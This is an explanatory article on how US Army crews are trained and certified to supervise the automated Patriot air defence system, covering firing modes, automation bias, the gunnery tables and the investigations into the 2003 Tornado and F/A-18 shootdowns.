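# Training and certifying crews to supervise automated air defence systems

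## What a crew does when the air defence system is automated

An automated air defence system can find, identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles with very little human action. Patriot, the US Army's main system of this kind, entered service in 1984. During an attack, a radar and a computer carry out most of these steps. A few people in a shelter watch the displays, set limits on what the system may fire at and, hardest of all, step in when it is wrong. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Army researchers have since questioned whether the Army's training prepares crews to catch such mistakes.

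### The battery and its crew

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon. Newer versions also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle before they attack). According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, eighteen countries operate the system.

The basic fighting unit is the battery. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a field manual for Patriot battalions, lists its main parts: a radar, a power plant, a mast for the radio antennas, eight launching stations and the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter. Only the shelter has people in it during an engagement. The launchers receive their commands over fibre-optic cable or by radio.

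Two operators sit at consoles at the front of the shelter. A panel above and between them shows the state of each launcher and the number of missiles ready to fire. White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* describes a crew of three on a Gulf deployment: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer and the assistant supervise the engagements. According to *MOS 14E* (2019), the U.S. Army's profile of the enlisted operator's job, the officer authorises a shot and the operator launches the missile.

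Several batteries make up a battalion, which normally fights as a whole. Its control post, the information and coordination central, is a shelter nearly identical to a battery's, with one console for a tactical director and one for the director's assistant. The Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes the directors discussing the identity of aircraft with the brigade above them on one voice circuit, while the assistants discuss engagements with it on another. The battalion's computer combines the tracks from all the batteries. A track is the system's record of one detected object, with its position, motion and presumed identity. When sources disagree about whose aircraft a track represents, the battalion post resolves the conflict. It also works out which battery should shoot at each target, except for ballistic missiles.

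A battery crew therefore seldom has to judge a target from its own screen alone. First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer whom White interviewed, said her crew depended heavily on higher echelons to tell it what was a threat. But the links to those echelons can fail, and the 1997 manual allows for a battery that fights autonomously, with no higher authority to ask.

### The path of one track

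When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track and classifies the object by type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself). Identification is a separate step that labels the object friendly, hostile or unknown. Some of the evidence comes from identification friend or foe, an electronic interrogation that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. More comes from other units and from people who know which flights to expect.

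At this stage, an operator can select a track with a cursor and then call up its data and flight history, send another interrogation, assign an identity by hand, or drop the track. The computer ranks the hostile tracks by threat.

A setting called the weapons control status determines what the battery may shoot at. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. A change of status can therefore make the same unidentified aircraft a permitted target one day and off limits the next.

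If the engagement goes ahead, the computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers. The radar picks up the missile in flight and guides it towards the target, and the missile uses its own seeker in the final approach. The crew can still intervene after launch. The U.S. Army manual lists three overrides. "Hold fire" stops the engagement of a target and destroys any missile already on its way. "Cease fire" also stops the engagement but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against one particular track. According to Foster, operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage.

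### Semi-automatic and automatic firing

Patriot detects, tracks and classifies objects automatically in both of its operating modes, but the modes differ in how the system fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer presents its evaluation and launches no missile until an operator gives the command. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In semi-automatic mode, the crew still approves or refuses a shot based on the machine's classification of the target. If that classification is wrong, requiring human approval protects people only if the operator has some reason to doubt the display.

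In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the manufacturer telling him that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly operational in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, and he presents his account as a personal one. Safeguard was meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the tolerance for a mistaken shot was very high. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where an ambiguous track may be a friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

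When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles approach too fast for a person to take part in each step of the engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds.

Sources differ on how much control a crew keeps after the switch to automatic mode. According to the U.S. Army manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. The manual also describes a wider practice of "management by exception", in which controllers prevent forbidden engagements instead of directing every permitted one. Hawley objects that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement under way. Both accounts can be right, because the override buttons exist but an operator must already suspect that something is wrong with the track to use one in time.

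Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, offers a similar choice between firing on human command and firing unless a human intervenes. Its operators work in the ship's combat information centre. Their team is much larger than a Patriot crew, and their captain is on board.

### Supervisory control and its weak points

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The machine runs the process, while people set its goals, watch it and intervene when needed. The concept comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who was thinking about spacecraft so distant that signals took minutes or hours to reach them. Ground controllers could not steer such a craft from moment to moment, so some of the control had to be on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for commanders and system designers, applies the idea to air defence. It reviews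 existing research and reports no new experiment.

Sheridan listed five functions that usually stay with people: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. A Patriot crew does much of its teaching before any attack begins. When the battery sets up at a new site, the crew enters the data the computer needs there, including a map of the terrain that blocks part of the radar's view. A poor entry can affect what the machine does many hours later. Once an attack is under way, the crew mostly monitors and intervenes, and Hawley judges that people are very poor at both.

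Monitoring takes vigilance, which means sustained attention to displays on which almost nothing unusual happens. Studies cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated operators have difficulty watching such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. This finding comes from general research on vigilance and was not measured in a Patriot shelter, but it is a reason to expect trouble there. Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can make the entries without thinking about what they mean.

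After the 2003 shootdowns, an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss in Texas, led to the Army Research Laboratory's work on Patriot crews. He asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The boredom is the vigilance problem, and Hawley interprets the panic as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, a tactical control officer might notice a new track, realise that it is on the route friendly aircraft take back from their missions, and expect it to descend towards their airfield. The officer would then have grounds to question a "hostile" label if one appeared. An operator who has spent the shift looking at an uneventful screen has to assemble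 the same picture from nothing, with only seconds to do it. Hawley notes considerable evidence that people who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to respond to it.

A different weakness is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, as when the display labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile and the operator authorises the shot. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not report it. For example, an intruder triggers no alert, and the operator, who could have identified it from its flight path, never looks.

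The distinction matters for training because doubting what is on a screen is a different habit from searching for what is missing from it. The distinction is less clear in automatic mode, where an operator can accept the system's bad advice by doing nothing.

### Why automation can demand more expertise

Hawley calls the idea that less skilled people can run a machine that does most of the work one of the most common myths about automation. The argument against it starts from how designers divide the work.

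When designers automate everything a machine can do, people are left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. In air defence, the machine handles the clear-cut tracks and the crew handles the ambiguous ones, which require the most judgement. But crew members get less practice than operators of older systems did, because the routine engagements that used to build skill now run without them. They also need to understand how the computer classifies tracks, because otherwise they can't tell which situations its logic handles well and which it doesn't.

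Hawley and colleagues add that the tasks left to the crew may not form a coherent job. To intervene sensibly, people need a mental model of how the process behaves and how their own inputs affect it, and a set of unrelated duties makes that model hard to form. Someone who has nothing sensible to do while the system runs normally is unlikely to take over well when it fails.

Hawley is arguing for better preparation more than against automation. He accepts that a mass of ballistic missiles arriving together would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement, and he treats both too little and too much trust in the machine as faults. He wants a crew that has learned from experience when to leave the system alone and when to look more closely. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

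Hawley is much less sure that training can produce the crew he wants. By 2017 he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, better training could reduce the number of wrong shots without making the crew a reliable safeguard. The remaining risk would have to be addressed through the design of the system or rules on when to use the automatic mode. Hawley bases his doubts on long experience and research from several industries, but this evidence does not establish how much a Patriot crew could improve with different training.

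### Skills, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the work of people who control machines into three levels. Hawley and colleagues used his scheme to describe air defence, and it helps in judging what a given kind of training can teach.

Skill-based performance runs without conscious control once a person has decided to act. An experienced operator moves the cursor to a track, selects it and calls up its data without thinking about the keys.

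In rule-based performance, the operator deliberately follows a known rule. For example, "weapons tight" status permits fire only at tracks identified as hostile, so if a track is unknown, the operator withholds fire and interrogates it again. The border between rule-based and automatic performance shifts with practice, so a sequence that a novice recites step by step may be automatic for a veteran.

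Crews need knowledge-based performance when no rule fits the situation. Suppose the display shows a ballistic missile, but no other unit reports a launch and the track comes from a direction where the enemy has no known launchers. The crew has to reason from what it understands about the radar, the enemy and the friendly aircraft nearby, and it may have half a minute to do so. Hawley and colleagues would let either people or machines do the skill-based work, divide the rule-based work between them, and reserve the knowledge-based work for people. Crews can learn the first two levels well through repetition, because someone can write down the correct sequence in advance and score them against it. No one can do that for a situation that nobody foresaw. Researchers on training make a similar distinction between routine expertise, which is reliable performance in situations that are what they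 appear to be, and adaptive expertise, which is the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal and work out a response.

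## The written standards for certifying crews

The US Army certifies Patriot soldiers and crews in twelve graded steps called gunnery tables, each a group of tasks that a soldier or crew has to perform in front of an evaluator. Table I is mostly about setting up and maintaining the equipment. By Table XII, a crew has to move the battery, set it up again and fight a high-intensity simulated air battle.

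The most detailed public account of the tables is in a guide for battalion commanders, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007). Hawley and Mares reproduced the task list and record forms of the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment. They used the battalion's programme as a worked example and considered it an excellent structure on which to build better training. Such documents show what a battalion intended its crews to be able to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what the crews could do, because a task list does not show how strictly evaluators applied it.

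### School before the first table

Future Patriot operators enlist as general air defence soldiers, according to Coyer's *MOS 14E Patriot Fire Control Enhanced Operator / Maintainer* (2026), a recruiting video. The Army then assigns each recruit a specialty based on its openings and the skills the recruit shows in basic training. Those who will operate the consoles become 14Es, the Army's code for Patriot fire control operators, and those who will crew the launchers become 14Ts.

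Patriot launcher specialists complete ten weeks of basic training and another thirteen at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, according to Operation Military Kids' *Army Patriot Operator-Maintainer (MOS 14T) Guide For 2026*, an unofficial careers guide. Operating the consoles is a different job, so the thirteen-week figure doesn't show how long console operators practise air battles at school.

New operators nominally hold the first certification when they reach a unit. Unit personnel often told Army researchers that graduates of the 14E course were certified to Table IV, but unit trainers generally doubted that these graduates, or officers arriving from the Officers' Basic Course, met that standard. Hawley and Mares did not take a side, but they advised units to take new soldiers through the basics again, particularly if more than a month had passed since school. The battalion's programme describes air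 battle skills as "highly perishable".

Batteries also have warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance* (2026), a video from DVIDS, the US military's media service, features one who is his battery's "systems tactician". Warrant officers have their own advanced course at Fort Sill.

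Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, wrote that most air defenders' training emphasises technical knowledge of their system over decision-making and problem solving. Experts often acquired those skills over a whole career. Graves worked for the Army's behavioural research institute, and the three based this judgement on their earlier research into air defence training.

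### Tables I to IV: the individual operator

In the 5th Battalion's programme, a new soldier has 90 days from arrival to finish the first four tables. Table I has thirteen tasks. The soldier sets up the engagement control station and packs it up, starts the system using both the automatic and manual procedures, and does maintenance checks on the shelter, radar, power plant and radios.

In Table II, the soldier learns what every switch and on-screen tab on the console does, what the Patriot symbols mean and how the alert states work, and then practises the drill that makes the station ready for action.

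The first air battles come in Table III and range in difficulty from level 1 to level 4 on the Army's Reticule Aim Level scale. Soldiers also learn how to lay out a basic defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, which reports a crew must make, and how to decide whether to fix a fault or keep fighting with it.

Table IV is the examination for the block. The soldier enters the terrain map, prepares the station, fights a battle at level 5 and answers questions about the system and the unit's procedures. The table also includes checks on a five-ton truck, and every crew member must hold a licence to drive the crew's equipment.

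### Tables V to XII: the crew

The battalion assesses crews from Table V onwards. The deadlines for all three blocks count from the soldier's arrival in the unit, so a delay in the basic block leaves less time for the next one.

| Block | Tables | Who is assessed | Days from arrival | Final air battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | I–IV | Individual | 90 | Level 5, low intensity |
| Intermediate | V–VIII | Crew | 180 | Level 11, medium intensity |
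| Advanced | IX–XII | Crew | 270 | Level 16, high intensity |

In Table V, the crew designs a defence for the coming scenario, works through the orders that divide up the airspace, compiles data books for the site and the system, fights battles at levels 6 to 9, and practises responding to a missile misfire. Table VI covers movement by day, from reconnoitring a new position to setting up the radios and a command post there. The crew rehearses the tasks from both tables in Table VII and is tested on them in Table VIII. It works under varying threats from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons throughout.

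The advanced block repeats this pattern at a higher level. Table IX has the same planning tasks as Table V, with battles at levels 12 to 15. Table X has the same movement tasks as Table VI, but at night. Table XI is the rehearsal and Table XII the test. Table XII lists the same seven tasks as Table VIII, word for word: reconnoitre and occupy a position, pack up, set up, fight aircraft, fight ballistic missiles, reload missiles and run a command post. However, the crew needs a deeper knowledge of tactics, and the air battle is harder.

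Only twelve of the list's 82 entries are air battles. The count doesn't measure how long a crew spends on each entry, and one air battle may take far longer than a maintenance check. The wording of the entries matters more than their number. All twelve air battles are described as operations against enemy aircraft or ballistic missiles. No entry on the list mentions a friendly aircraft that the system has misclassified, or a decision to withhold fire, although such cases were central to the 2003 shootdowns.

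The scenarios may include cases in which the system mislabels an aircraft or missile. Crews have to process airspace orders in Tables V and IX, and those orders help keep friendly aircraft and friendly missiles apart. But Hawley and Mares explain the levels only as degrees of difficulty, and a battle can become more difficult because more missiles arrive at once. A crew could become very good at handling a crowded screen without ever meeting a false label. Under the written standard, the scenario writer decides whether a crew practises questioning the system.

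### Sergeant Jones's record

The battalion's documents include a completed sample form that records the progress of a Sergeant Jones, a tactical control assistant, from arrival to Table XII. Jones may be fictional, and the form names a battery in a different battalion, but it still gives an idea of the pace considered reasonable by the person who filled it in.

Jones arrived on 4 April 1994, passed Table I a month later, and had passed Tables II, III and IV by 10 June, the 67th day. In crew training, Jones's crew passed Table V on 20 June but did not complete Table VI, the daytime move, until 6 August, the longest gap on the form. The crew reached Table VIII on 10 September, Jones's 159th day and three weeks before the deadline.

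The advanced block went much faster. Jones dates Table IX to 24 September, Table X to 28 September and Table XI to 30 September. Table XII followed on 24 October, less than seven months after arrival, whereas Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a tactical control officer.

It is unclear from the dates what the advanced tables add. Jones's crew took three months to get from Table IV to Table VIII, then passed three advanced tables within a week. The crew may have practised for them earlier, or found the tasks easy because it had just done nearly the same ones. Either way, it had little time between tables to learn from mistakes.

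A separate form records the crew. Second Lieutenant Farrell, the tactical control officer, had arrived in March, and Specialist Lease, the communications operator, the previous October. All three crew members have the same Table VIII date, which was day 177 for Farrell, three days before the limit, and day 319 for Lease, far beyond it. Lease may have certified earlier with another crew, or the battalion may have set its deadlines after someone drew up this form. The form shows that the certificate belonged to three named people who had passed together. Hawley and Mares reproduce no rule for what happened to the certificate when a crew member left.

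### "Go" ratings and the people who give them

At the end of each block, soldiers need a "Go" on every task that applies to their position. A "Go" means the evaluator saw the soldier perform the task to standard. There is no partial credit, so a soldier can't make up for a poor radio check by performing excellently in the air battle.

This method works well for a fixed procedure such as setting up the station, but an air battle is harder to score this way. A crew that shoots down every incoming missile may have checked each track carefully, or it may have accepted everything the computer recommended in a scenario where the computer happened to be right. The crew would get the same score either way unless the evaluator also judged how it reached its decisions.

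Hawley and Mares argued that checks on separate tasks are necessary but cannot establish that someone is competent at the whole job. To test that, they wanted crews to fight benchmark scenarios with stated objectives and a known level of difficulty. The battalion's numbered levels already provide some of this, but the task list does not describe good judgement in a level 11 or 16 battle in a way that would let an evaluator recognise it.

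The battalion called its programme a "check ride", an aviation term for a test flight with an examiner on board. In aviation, the examiner often comes from outside the pilot's unit. At least some senior evaluators in Patriot battalions belong to the battalion they evaluate. DVIDS (2015) interviewed Sergeant First Class Kevin Timmons, the master evaluator of the 1st Battalion, 62nd Air Defense Artillery, while the battalion was completing Table VIII. An evaluator in that position knows the crews and their equipment well, but he also works for a commander who needs the unit to pass before it can deploy.

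Hawley and Mares considered the risk from this conflict of interest serious enough to ask commanders for a separate quality check on the evaluations, with the instruction "No rubber rulers!", although the conflict doesn't show that anyone passed a weak crew. They pointed out that units are turbulent and that other duties compete for time. The Army also has a Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting team at Fort Bliss. A team that assesses many units can compare them, unlike a battalion's own evaluator. The team's simulator operators received copies of the training software that Graves and colleagues developed.

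### Table VIII and permission to deploy

Table VIII matters most because a Patriot unit has to pass it to qualify for deployment. Timmons told DVIDS that it shows a unit is "trained and ready to assume a real world mission" anywhere in the world. Yet it comes at the end of the intermediate block, so on the 5th Battalion's scale a crew could go to war after passing a battle at level 11, without ever having fought one at level 16. Some of the experts Army researchers interviewed after 2003 called the certificate a learner's permit.

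The 2015 certification at Fort Hood, Texas, followed several weeks in which the soldiers slept and worked in a mock deployed camp. The battery packed up its equipment, drove in convoy to a site that a reconnaissance team had surveyed, and set everything up again. The soldiers in the engagement control station then confirmed from a row of green lights that every launcher was working.

The three main parts of the test assess whether the battery's equipment and people are ready for the mission, whether the battery can move, and whether its crews can fight an air battle. Public accounts focus on movement. The DVIDS story from 2015 describes packing and setting up at length but does not cover the air battle. In *1/1 ADA soldiers conduct Gunnery Table VII evaluations* (Pulliam, 2021), a soldier on Okinawa talks about being able to pick up and set up the system. By contrast, *1-62 ADA Conducts Table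 8 Gunnery Drill to Build Air Defense Readiness* (Epperley, 2026) describes the test as an evaluation of how well crews "detect, track, and engage simulated aerial threats".

Army photographers can show a launcher being unloaded much more easily than the displays inside the shelter, so the public record's emphasis on trucks and launchers is not evidence that evaluators care mainly about them. But the record is thinnest on the part of the test that bears most directly on whether a crew would catch a misclassified aircraft.

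Batteries take Table VIII repeatedly. One sergeant at Fort Hood said the 2015 attempt was his whole battery's first since it returned from a deployment in 2014. The same battalion was running the test again in February 2026. THAAD is a separate Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does. Davis (2013), in *A-4 THAAD trains for, completes 'Gunnery Tables'*, calls the equivalent certification for a THAAD battery "bi-annual", which can mean either twice a year or once every two years. The Patriot reports fit a cycle that follows deployments, but they do not establish a fixed interval.

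After Table XII, crews in the 5th Battalion's programme enter a sustainment block. They read manuals, attend tactical seminars and take periodic refresher training for as long as they stay in the unit. The programme has no Table XIII, so these crews face no harder formal test.

### Master gunners and Top Gun officers

Each battalion relies on a few soldiers who know the system much better than a newly certified crew does. The Army trains its enlisted experts, the master gunners, in a ten-week course at Fort Sill. *Soldiers prepare for gunnery training* (Robertson, 2013) reports that the course was open to sergeants ranked staff sergeant or higher from both the console and launcher specialties. Graduates return to their units as system experts and trainers.

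The course was hard to pass. In 2010, a battalion of the 31st Air Defense Artillery Brigade noticed that only 65 percent of students graduated and set up a two-week preparatory course that used a tabletop Patriot simulator. By 2013, the average graduation rate was 72 percent, while the brigade's own soldiers had graduated at a rate of 85 percent since the preparatory course began. The extra two weeks may well have helped, but Robertson, who wrote for the brigade, doesn't compare its students' experience with that of other students. One student, a launcher platoon sergeant, said he had previously had only "a vague understanding of the processes".

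The Army created a six-week Patriot Top Gun course for officers in response to experience in the 2003 Iraq war and feedback from commanders. Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* requires students to score at least 90 percent on the written examination for each module. They may retake a failed examination once, and a second failure sends them back to their unit. They must also design a Patriot defence and present it to a review panel.

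The Top Gun course is a stricter academic test than anything in the 5th Battalion's task list. But Fort Sill says it is not an air battle management course, even though the reports from Iraq had pointed to air battle skills as well as planning. Graduates learn more about how the system works and how to position it, and the Army expects them to pass that knowledge on as mentors. Any benefit to a lieutenant at the console therefore depends on how much time a graduate in the battalion has to teach.

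### What the public can read

The battalion's task list refers soldiers to Army manuals for the details of each task. RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner* is a copy of course information on a forum for soldiers. Its reading list includes manuals on the Patriot gunnery programme, operations and tactics, and marks the manual of air defence planning data as secret. The 1997 U.S. Army field manual for Patriot battalions is public but refers readers to a classified volume for data on what the system can do. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) is approved for unlimited public release.

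An enemy could use the same data to get past the system, so there is reason to keep it secret, but the secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. They can see that a crew must fight an air battle to pass Table VIII. Without knowing which objects Patriot tends to confuse, and under what conditions, they can't tell whether the test resembles the battles most likely to go wrong.

### New specialties and a new command network

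In April 2026, the Army announced a new specialty, 14W, and news reports disagreed about what it meant for Patriot operators. Military Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) reported that the Army would merge the console and launcher specialties into a single job covering Patriot and THAAD, and would recruit about 300 soldiers before the specialty started on 1 October. The military news site Task & Purpose reported that the new soldiers would work alongside the existing specialists and "in some cases possibly replace" them.

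The Army's documents fit the second account better. The U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) describes a repairer who finds faults in air defence equipment, fixes it and inspects it. The summary of duties does not mention supervising engagements. The Army was also still advertising the 14E job in July, three months after the announcement. If a full merger follows, operators will have to learn to repair two systems as well as fight with one or both of them, and they will have to divide their time between console practice and everything else.

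The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a command network that connects different types of radar and launcher, may bring a larger change for crews. It lets a crew use information from sensors beyond its own battery. The U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025) reports that Poland had brought a Patriot force with this network into full service.

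Much of the 5th Battalion's list would carry over to such a force, because crews would still have to move, set up and reload, but Table II would transfer less easily because it covers the switches, tabs and symbols of Patriot's own consoles. A network may also give crews more evidence to question a doubtful track, but they would have to understand where each piece came from and how reliable it was. In 2007, Hawley and Mares expected joining air defence systems together to make the operators' work more demanding. They regarded 270 days as too short even for a crew learning only Patriot.

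## Investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Several inquiries followed. The Royal Air Force (RAF), US Central Command (the headquarters that ran the war) and the Defense Science Board (a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense) published summaries of their findings. The US Army's board of inquiry reported in secret, and its criticisms of training became public mainly because Hawley quoted them.

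### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*. The fullest public account of their deaths is the ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

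The Patriot crew's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, and the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that a fully connected battery would have had.

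At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards the base. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew interrogated the track and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on one in self-defence. The crew launched a Patriot missile, which hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

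The crew had acted as the Army had trained it to. According to the board, Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board considered this crew fully trained, but found that its training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news item, reports that Central Command found no negligence. An evaluator who scored the engagement as a series of "Go" ratings might have found few faults.

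Waiting might have been the most useful check. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting is seriously risky when the display shows a missile that homes on the battery's own radar. If there was time, the crew could also have asked the neighbouring battery's crew what they saw.

Accounts differ widely on how much time the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, since neither account defines the starting point. A minute is enough time for a crew to make a radio call or recheck the track's data, but in ten seconds it can do little except follow habit.

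### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each track before the system could fire. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The routine order to make the launchers ready thus became, in effect, an order to fire at any ballistic missile track the computer had already chosen to engage. This arrangement was at most about ten days old on the night of the second shootdown.

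Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s that passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected it, and its operators concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. The reports made all of them "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

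Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives more detail about the display in the second battery, which he identifies as Echo Battery. He was a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion but left Echo before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that the screen showed a ballistic missile tracked by several batteries, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's position. It did not resemble any of the false tracks the soldiers had seen. Intelligence officers had also told the battalion to expect heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

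The tactical director at the battalion's control post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the system fired at once. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot what the order would do.

Press reports of Central Command's summary differ on what this order was. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were then launched. The quotation fits what Hawley and Riggs describe, so the Post probably reported the result of the order as the order itself.

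A simple check of the track's data would have shown Echo's crew whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone could look.

The check may or may not have exposed the mistake, because accounts differ on what the radar was tracking. Central Command, and Hawley in 2007, said that operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. By 2017, Hawley was saying that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor, searching for that missile on its final approach, found the F/A-18 instead. If the radar was tracking the aircraft, its speed should have shown that it wasn't a missile, but a false track's data might have looked much like a missile's, and the crew would have needed some other reason to doubt it.

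A few seconds later, the display showed that the system had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crews celebrated. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an F/A-18. Nothing on the crew's screen indicated a mistake.

The battalion knew that some of the symbols on its screens could be wrong, but had no reliable way of learning which ones. Before the invasion, Riggs had watched soldiers in Kuwait track what appeared to be an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer said he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had also experienced false tracks, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, no one told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

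### Causes other than training

The British board listed "firing doctrine and crew training" among eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Another was the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based these on the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

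Electronic identification failed on both sides. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a type of power failure that might give the aircrew no warning. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that the transponder answered any interrogation during the mission. The Patriot battery's encrypted interrogator was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure affecting the whole transponder would have prevented a reply in Mode 1 too, but the board still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

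The aircrew had no reason to suspect any of this. Procedures existed for flying with a failed transponder, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The board also found the instructions on the subject misleading. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return. It might have taken a different route if planners had allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

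The board did not rank its eight factors, but it was more confident about some than others. It said that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. A delay in firing would "probably" have led the computer to reclassify the track, and a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew "more likely" to recognise a friendly aircraft. This suggests that a working transponder would have protected the aircraft more reliably than a more sceptical crew.

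Officials who summarised the case also emphasised the equipment and the rules. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He cited the transponder, the classification criteria and the rules of engagement as examples of causes, but did not mention training.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and reported similar weaknesses in its public summary. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had ever properly fixed it. Radars on the ground, on ships and in the air did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection.

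Better training would not have prevented some of these failures, such as the missing codes and the Tornado's faulty transponder. But when the other safeguards had failed, the crew was the only safeguard left, and it had little training in recognising a false alarm.

### What the inquiries found about training

Within six months of the shootdowns, an Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), acknowledged that training problems and poor connections between systems might have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents.

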